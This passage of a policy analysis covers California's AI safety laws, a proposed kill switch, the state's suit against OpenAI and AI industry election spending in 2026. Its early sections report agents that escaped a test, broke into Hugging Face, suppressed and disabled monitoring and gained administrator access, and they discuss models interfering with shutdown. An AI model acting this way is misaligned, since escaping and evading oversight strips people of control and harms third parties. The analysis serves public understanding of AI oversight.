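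The incidents also cast doubt on how well companies monitor their own models. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and the company has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. This is a problem for a law like SB 53, which relies on companies to report on themselves. However, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, so the break-in is better evidence of what a model can do in a laboratory than of what a released product will do.

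The public mood also changed. Kuang reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September warned that AI could "kill all humans", and that former colleagues quickly agreed. That month Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. This change may have mattered to Newsom as much as the hacking did. In 2024 he would have had to go against most of the industry to sign a strict bill, but now some of its leaders were asking for rules.

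### What companies had to report

SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in or most of the other intrusions. An agent could read a foreign government's health records without triggering a report, as long as nobody was physically harmed and the model did not deceive its own developer in the process.

In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This was more likely than the Hugging Face break-in to require a report under SB 53. The law requires one when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential, so the public cannot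 find out whether OpenAI filed one.

State officials had to get their information in other ways. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sent the company subpoenas. He says it replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

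### Two laws and four questions

In the second week of September, Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations, outside bodies with the expertise to check AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity. Legislators had been working on both bills since 2025, well before the break-ins.

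These laws create a supply of inspectors but do not require frontier developers to hire them, so the inspectors may have few clients. By contrast, SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, a year before the rules for auditors were due, and so risked creating demand for a profession that hardly existed.

On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to carry out the first steps of the auditor law. It also told the agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

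- making large frontier developers host a verification organization inside their labs for regular audits and evaluations;
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file independently verified;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with a verification organization checking continually that it works;
- adding loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones, to those that companies must report.

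Each question returned to something that Newsom had vetoed or that legislators had cut from SB 53 a year earlier. His office overstated one of them in *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), which mentioned a proposal for outsiders to write companies' safety plans, but the order asked only about checking those plans.

Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies the design of regulation; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) quotes Nelson praising the order for addressing "not whether to govern AI,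 but how". She was right that the order had already framed its questions around stronger oversight, which limits how much the panel's support proves. The panel also had less than eight weeks, whereas Newsom's first group of experts had taken almost nine months and had included a prominent opponent of SB 1047.

### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The table compares its main recommendations with the two earlier texts, using summaries of the report from the Governor of California and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

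| Recommendation of November 2026 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Compared with SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must show that they can shut down their models | Required for copies they controlled | No duty | Revived, with outside verification |
| Officials may order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Only a court could have given an order | No power | Goes further |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Yearly audit of compliance | No duty | Goes further |
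| The state licenses auditors and can revoke licences | Binding rules for auditors, but no licence | No provision | Goes further |
| The state sets baseline safety standards | Companies wrote plans that had to meet reasonable care | Companies set their own standards | Goes further |
| Critical incidents reported within 48 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Goes further |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Covered contractors | Covers certain employees | Revived and extended |
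| A surcharge on auditors' fees pays for CalCompute | Planned the cluster, without money | Planned the cluster, without money | Goes further |
| Developers disclose the computing they use to automate AI development | No duty | No duty | New |
| The state may cap the use of AI to design AI | No power | No power | New |

The state-set standards are a bigger change than the kill switch that made the headlines. SB 1047 let each company choose its methods, while under the new proposal officials would decide in advance what every developer must do. Anthropic resisted this in 2024, but Amodei wrote that he expected detailed rules to make sense in two or three years. The report came out a little over two years later.

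The governor's office says the standards would apply to all AI companies. This addresses the complaint in the 2024 veto message that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. But a rule for everyone can burden startups that will never build anything dangerous, a problem Wiener had avoided with his $100 million minimum. The agency would require only developers of large systems to prove that a shutdown works.

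Licensing is meant to address a conflict of interest, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The agency suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies itself. That would weaken the pressure, but the state would need enough expert staff to match evaluators to models.

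The cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047's nearest equivalent was a line in the safety plan about the possibility of someone using a model to build another dangerous one. The 2026 proposal would let the state limit automated AI research once it created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

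Such a cap would be hard to write. AI already does a large share of the programming at the leading companies, so the state would have to distinguish a model that helps engineers from one that replaces them. Disclosing how labs use their computing would help only a little, because a lab that devoted 5 percent of its machines to agents running their own experiments might be closer to the danger than one that devoted 30 percent to agents fixing software bugs.

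### Whether a shutdown order would work

According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. OpenAI never refused to stop the attack on Hugging Face because it did not know about it. A state official could not have ordered a shutdown until somebody noticed the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already stopped it. The 48-hour deadline would also have started too late, even though the attack lasted about 60 hours, because it starts when a company learns of an incident. The recommendations on monitoring and independent testing would probably do more good for this type of accident.

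A shutdown also has to work if the model interferes with it. Agents have disabled monitoring inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to its systems. A switch that depended on those systems might fail when the company needed it, so engineers would have to put it where no model could reach it. Ongoing outside checks are useful because a company can sincerely believe its switch works without ever having really tested it. Even a perfect switch would not stop copies running on machines that an agent had taken over elsewhere, or copies that strangers had downloaded as open weights.

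Officials would also have to know when to use the power. The governance blog Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objected on 23 November that California's proposal, like two others it discussed, assumed that someone could recognize an imminent catastrophe without defining the evidence that would justify a shutdown. A simple calculation shows why this matters. An order is worth giving if

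chance that the danger is real × harm it would prevent > cost of the shutdown

Suppose switching off a widely used model for three days would cost its users and developer $150 million. If the order would prevent $500 million of damage, officials should want to be at least 30 percent sure that the danger is real. If it would prevent $10 billion of damage, 1.5 percent is enough. These figures are invented, but the certainty an official needs can clearly vary twentyfold with the size of the harm. A statute that said only "emergency" would leave each official to guess how sure to be.

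A company that fears a shutdown order also has a reason to understate its incidents. The state depends on companies' reports to know when to act, so a shutdown power with vague triggers could make those reports less candid. Clear triggers would reduce this problem, as would a rule that companies won't face an order if they report and contain an incident quickly. The proposal is already close to such a rule because it targets companies that refuse to act.

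Under the vetoed bill, a judge would have decided whether to order a shutdown at the attorney general's request. Judges can act within a day in an emergency, and they require evidence. Giving the power to officials is quicker but removes that check, so a bill that did this would presumably need to let the company appeal to a court soon after the shutdown.

### How the labs and advocates responded

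Anthropic said it was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. The statement came from its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had helped shape SB 53 as one of the three leaders of Newsom's first expert group. OpenAI had already asked California for more regulation in August. After Bonta sued, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company wanted "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". Neither company's statement endorsed a state shutdown order.

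The trade associations that fought SB 53 have reason to resist much of this, because the agency recommended more reporting and wider whistleblower protection, and in 2025 they wanted less of both. They also asked for duties based on a model's risk, regardless of who developed it. Standards that cover every developer come closer to that request than either of Wiener's bills did, though the associations presumably wanted lighter duties on large companies rather than heavier duties on small ones.

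Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) summarized praise that the governor's office had collected from safety advocates. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report "sharp and tightly focused". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, urged Newsom and the legislature to act immediately. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, suggested a special session or the use of existing powers. These quotations are weak evidence of wider support because Newsom's office chose them and AVERI has an interest in compulsory audits.

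Ziosi and colleagues provided better evidence a week before the report, when they named similar gaps in SB 53: too little information about serious incidents, too few evaluators, and nothing to address self-improving AI. The two documents were not fully independent, though, because one of the paper's writers had since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted.

Some critics wanted stronger measures. CalMatters' *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), a guest commentary, argued that a switch alone would not keep AI under control. AI Special Session objected to holding the research cap in reserve because it might be too late to act once the danger was clear. This is a serious objection to any standby power, since someone must first detect a risk that could grow quickly inside a private company. But an immediate cap is also difficult, as nobody yet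 knows where to set it.

### The suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court without waiting for new legislation. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he began investigating after the Hugging Face attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable".

The complaint relies on two laws, one concerned mainly with OpenAI's statements and the other with its conduct. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can seek up to $2,500 for each violation without showing that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not.

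A public nuisance is something that endangers health or interferes with property for a considerable number of people. In 2017 a California appeals court applied the idea to business practices, holding three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They later settled for $305 million. The companies' knowledge was central to that case, so it matters to Bonta that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The comparison is weaker on harm, because the paint was already poisoning children in many homes. Bonta has a limited number of past victims and is asking a judge to treat the risk of the next escape as part of the nuisance.

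Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is a fair point, but it is a better argument for a statute than against the suit. A judge who ruled for Bonta would set safety rules for one developer, with no state standards to draw on, while its competitors continued as before.

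SB 1047 would have made the case easier if the models were large enough for the bill to cover. The company would have owed a duty of reasonable care during training and testing, and the attorney general could have demanded its full safety plan without having to fight over a subpoena.

### What moved the governor

Legislators removed the audit duty from SB 53 less than three months after Newsom's experts recommended independent evaluation. Within two months of the break-ins, Newsom asked for outside verification, a kill switch and broader incident reports, so the break-ins probably prompted action that the evidence in reports had not.

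Newsom's political interests had changed too. Strict rules no longer meant a fight with the whole industry, and they gave him a way to attack Donald Trump. In both his September and November announcements, he blamed the president for leaving AI companies to police themselves, and he visited Washington to promote the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation. Lost Coast Outpost noted that he was widely expected to run for president.

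The best explanation for why so many other officials acted at the same time is that the incidents changed what the public feared, and politicians with quite different careers responded to that change. Ambition cannot explain the timing. Pennsylvania's attorney general, a Republican, joined the demand for answers from OpenAI in August, before Newsom issued his order. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, with a full term ahead of him, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", nearly the words Yoshua Bengio had used in support of SB 1047.

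Newsom's actions have fallen short of his words, however. Since July he has signed laws that certify inspectors but do not require frontier developers to use them, and an order that asked for advice. Imposing the duties he vetoed in 2024 would still require a bill. In late November, with under six weeks left in office, he said he was "ready to go" on new laws but needed legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). The state constitution lets a governor call one without their agreement, but he cannot make legislators pass anything.

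### The timetable

Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Becerra takes office in January and has promised to move quickly. Wolffe reported on 2 December that Newsom's planned order would let agencies prepare to carry out AI safety laws before the legislature passes them.

The choice of session affects when any new duty would start. A law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, so a session ending on 31 December would put rules in force on 1 April 2027. An ordinary law that Becerra signed in the spring would take effect on 1 January 2028, two years after SB 1047's audits would have begun. An urgency clause would avoid that wait but needs two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where SB 53 got 45 even without audits or a shutdown duty.

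## Industry election spending and the push to override state laws

AI companies and their investors can spend money at elections against legislators who want to bring back SB 1047's duties, and Congress can pass a law that overrides whatever those legislators enact. Some of the same people are behind the election spending and the push for a federal law. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047 in a 14-page letter, became the largest donors to a political network that wants one national AI law to override the states' laws.

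### How a super PAC works

In the 2026 elections, a candidate for Congress could accept at most $3,500 per election from any one person and nothing directly from a company. A super PAC can take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertisements, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its advertising with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission.

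Nonprofit advocacy groups usually don't have to name their donors, and they can give to super PACs. If a company gives $10 million to such a nonprofit, which passes it on to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists only the nonprofit. Networks also move money among their own committees, so adding up what each committee raised may count the same dollar twice. The amounts a network announces, reports in its filings and spends on races can therefore be very different.

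The AI networks copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how such a group builds a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who favor regulation, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. The fund can also influence politicians it never targets, because they know it exists.

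### Who paid

Leading the Future began in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and while SB 53 was before the California Assembly. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on federal filings. Ron Conway, the investor who had opposed SB 1047, gave $500,000. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not disclose its donors.

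The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money raised by its nonprofits (NOTUS, 2026). Its lead super PAC reported only a little over $50 million for the same months. By April the network was announcing more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs' filings show $80.8 million for the whole election cycle, which leaves at least $59 million that the public cannot trace. Some of the disclosed money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

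Meta set up its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, lists $45 million for American Tech Excellence and $20 million for META California, both dormant in June 2026. The tracker counted only $1.9 million of Meta spending on races by 22 June. The California committee matters most for any successor to SB 1047 because it can spend on state races, while Leading the Future spent mostly on seats in Congress.

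The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run the arms. The network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic said the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Gage (2026) reported in *The AI Factions*, for the Higher Ground Institute, that the company had given $40 million by November.

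Sledge reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction is hard to check and may not matter much, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees its other money for campaigns. Public First Action gave at least $12.75 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Anthropic's staff also gave directly, including $1 million from Dario Amodei to the lead super PAC and $400,000 from Jan Leike, who had signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047.

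| Network | Announced or committed | Raised, according to filings | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million by April 2026, including nonprofits | $80.8 million | $37.6 million |
| Meta's committees | $65 million for the two largest | Not comparable | $1.9 million by 22 June 2026 |
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic to the parent nonprofit | $12.9 million | $23.3 million by 22 October 2026 |

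The last row comes from Citation Needed's *Public First*. The network seems to have spent more than it raised, presumably because the fundraising figure leaves out most transfers from the nonprofit.

It is also unclear which side spent more. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, put industry spending at $27.9 million on 6 November and spending by groups that want regulation at $44.4 million. The second figure includes smaller groups, some funded by AI company staff, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Citation Needed's total for Leading the Future alone is nearly $10 million above Gage's figure for the industry. Late filings may explain part of the gap. For one Senate race, Gage gives $3.2 million from federal records, while press reports gave $4.8 million. On either count, the industry did not vastly outspend its opponents, though many had expected it to when Leading the Future began.

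### Alex Bores and the Manhattan primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former Palantir engineer, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win. The primary was on 23 June.

Leading the Future opposed Bores through Think Big. The group said that it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead, which seems inconsistent with opposing a congressional candidate who favors regulation. Bores complained that the advertising would deter other lawmakers from trying to control the industry (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Public First then supported him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million.

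| | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, plus Larsen's pledge |
| Citation Needed, after the primary | $8.2 million | $13.2 million |
| The Next Web, 5 November | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million |

Bores, the RAISE Act co-author whom the industry had opposed, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost even though network spending on his side was about $1.60 for every dollar against him. That result shows little about the effect of money, because the attack ads may have hurt him more than the supportive ones helped, and the candidates also differed in ways unrelated to AI.

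Adam Kovacevich, who leads Chamber of Progress, a trade association that opposed SB 1047, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's side had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Anthropic's side failed by that standard too. The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

Leading the Future hardly used Fairshake's tactic of spending to defeat opponents against anyone but Bores. By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $8.2 million against candidates, all of it, to within rounding, against Bores. The other $29.4 million supported candidates the network favored.

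### Scott Wiener and Nancy Pelosi's seat

Scott Wiener was a more obvious target than Bores because he had written both SB 1047 and SB 53. He ran in San Francisco's 11th District to succeed Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, and in November Wiener faced another Democrat, Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi endorsed.

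In the June primary, Saikat Chakrabarti had raised $5.18 million, compared with $3.43 million for Wiener and $389,000 for Chan, according to CalMatters' *Direct Contributions to Candidates*. Chakrabarti still did not reach the general election. Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September, but Wiener remained $3 million ahead overall (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*).

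In October, Zhou (2026) reported in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Wiener, possibly more than Chan's whole campaign had. Transformer's tracker lists $3.5 million from the nonprofit to Abundant Future, which backed Wiener. The tracker's totals exclude this money because the support was indirect, so a reader looking only at AI super PACs would think they had ignored the race.

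At a debate that month, Chan questioned whether Wiener could be independent of an industry that was paying to support him, and Wiener answered that he had regulated that industry (Zhou (2026), in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Chan's question was reasonable, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules Congress writes. But Wiener wrote SB 1047 before this spending began, and he rejected several of Anthropic's requests, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents. The money looks more like a reward for his views than a way of changing them, though it might make him less willing to oppose Anthropic later.

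Wiener won, CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. The tracker lists no spending against him by Leading the Future, which had spent $8.2 million against Bores a few months earlier. The group may have expected him to win anyway, or it may have learned from New York that attacking an AI safety advocate draws money and attention to that person. Wiener will have limited power at first. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, notes that he enters the House as a freshman, though the new Democratic majority seems ready to regulate AI.

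### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November and gained more than 40 House seats. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage puts the total at $72.3 million.

Leading the Future had become cautious by then. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

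In a press statement, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The results by party suggest a simpler explanation. The table covers the contested races that Gage names, except Wiener's, which is left out because both candidates were Democrats.

| Backer | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
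| Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks won | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost; Ricketts won |

Eleven of these 12 candidates were Democrats who won or Republicans who lost, so party alone would have predicted their results, whichever side of the AI industry had funded them. Two smaller groups that attack industry-friendly candidates, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates. All 11 lost, but nearly all were Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

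Contests between two Democrats are more informative, because a national swing can't explain who wins. In Los Angeles, groups that want regulation spent about $1 million to replace Representative Jimmy Gomez with Angela Gonzales-Torres, and she won. Wiener won in San Francisco, but Bores lost despite having the most support of the three. Three races are too few to settle the question, particularly when the groups chose which ones to enter.

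Win rates are misleading for the same reason. A network that gives to members of Congress in safe seats will have a high win rate whether or not its advertisements work. It may still gain something, such as a friendly hearing, but election results do not measure that. Also, at least one advertisement from Leading the Future's network never mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026).

Analysts disagreed about how much AI influenced voters. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures, though voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 such measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll, which Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.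 Voters worried about their electricity bills could give the same answer as voters afraid of rogue models, so the poll is poor evidence of demand for a law like SB 1047. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggested that AI affected votes indirectly, through worries about the economy, corruption and the power of the wealthy.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future disagreed and promised to return in 2028.

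### The push for one federal law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can either set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, or forbid states from adding to the federal rules. Leading the Future wants Congress to do the latter.

In 2025 Congress came close to overriding state AI laws without setting a federal standard. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas on a shorter moratorium, then abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours later, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A week later Wiener added the safety plan and reporting duties to SB 53, which California could not have enforced under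 the House's moratorium.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and requested a legislative proposal for a uniform federal framework. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so its effect depended on winning in court or pressuring states with the loss of money. Governor Hochul signed the weakened RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January as planned.

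By 2026, the main proposals would override state safety rules in exchange for federal ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Transformer covered under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Leading the Future's side spent about $400,000 supporting Obernolte's re-election, and he won.

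In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have overridden some state laws. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

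The draft closely resembles the deterrence approach that Anthropic proposed to Wiener in July 2024. It is harder to reconcile with the company's donations to Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. The two positions are consistent only if the draft's safeguards were adequate, and the advocates who criticized it evidently thought they were not.

The midterms changed the bargaining over a federal AI law. Hashim expected a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thought Democrats could end up with 56 Senate seats. They would then need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require, and would have less reason to trade away state laws. But Trump would still have to sign the bill. Trahan (2026), in *Voters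 want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that her party could not wait until 2028. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the elections could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

### What this means for SB 53 and a new SB 1047

| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on SB 53 | Effect on a new SB 1047 |
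|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | The Senate removed it in July 2025 | Would have stopped enforcement | Would have stopped enforcement |
| Executive order | Signed in December 2025 | Does not void it, but invites lawsuits | Cannot block it, but could lead to a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law; lapses with the old Congress in January | At risk, depending on the final wording | At risk, especially if the duties overlap |
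| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | An obvious candidate for displacement | Stricter shutdown powers would be most exposed |
| The stronger bill Hashim expects | A forecast | Might survive in part | Might survive where federal law is silent |

No federal measure has voided SB 53, and none now prevents California from passing laws on audits or shutdown powers. Congress could pass a law in 2027 that does both. SB 53 would be among the first state laws at risk because, like the federal bills, it covers developers of frontier models.

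Rules from a special session this month could take effect while Congress is still negotiating, but a federal law might displace an ordinary state law before it takes effect. That risk could make legislators less eager to spend months on a bill, but it also gives them a reason to hurry, since members of Congress often find it harder to erase a rule that companies already follow than to forbid one that does not yet exist.

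SB 1047's supporters could still benefit from a federal law that overrode state rules. If that law required testing and government approval before release, it would block a new SB 1047 in California but impose stricter rules nationwide than the original bill. Many of the bill's opponents said in 2024 that frontier safety was Washington's job, and their response to such a law would help show whether they objected to state regulation or to the requirements themselves. Supporters would be worse off if a weak federal law also stopped states from going further.

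### Whether the spending deterred anyone

Legislators have not visibly retreated since Bores lost. His defeat is the main evidence that industry spending deters lawmakers, because he had warned that the campaign against him would frighten others. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who had defied White House pressure over his AI bill, won on the same day that Bores lost. Less than three months later, Newsom signed California's two laws on independent verification and AI auditors. The California legislature had also passed SB 53 in September 2025, a few weeks after Leading the Future announced its launch with a fund of about $100 million.

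Election spending could still have deterred legislators without leaving evidence, since those who decide not to introduce a bill do not usually announce it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were also softened after the industry had begun to organize. But companies had already won similar concessions in 2024 without a super PAC, so the timing is weak evidence that election money caused the changes.

The two networks' federal super PACs spent on races for Congress, so they threatened mainly state politicians who wanted seats there, as Bores and Wiener did. But Leading the Future also funded a PAC that backed Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where AI rules were in dispute.

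There is better evidence that the spending made AI safety more visible. Bores said after his defeat that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Axios reached a similar conclusion in June. A state legislator's primary became national news because two groups of AI investors were fighting over it, whereas few voters in 2024 had followed the argument about SB 1047. But the break-in at Hugging Face, the fights over data centers and fears about jobs also drew attention to AI in the same months, and they probably did more than the advertisements. Of these, only the break-in, like the Bores race, was directly about the dangers that SB 1047 addressed.

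Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, and Meta's $20 million committee for California was dormant as of June. Assembly members who vote on audits and shutdown powers in 2027 will be up for reelection in 2028.
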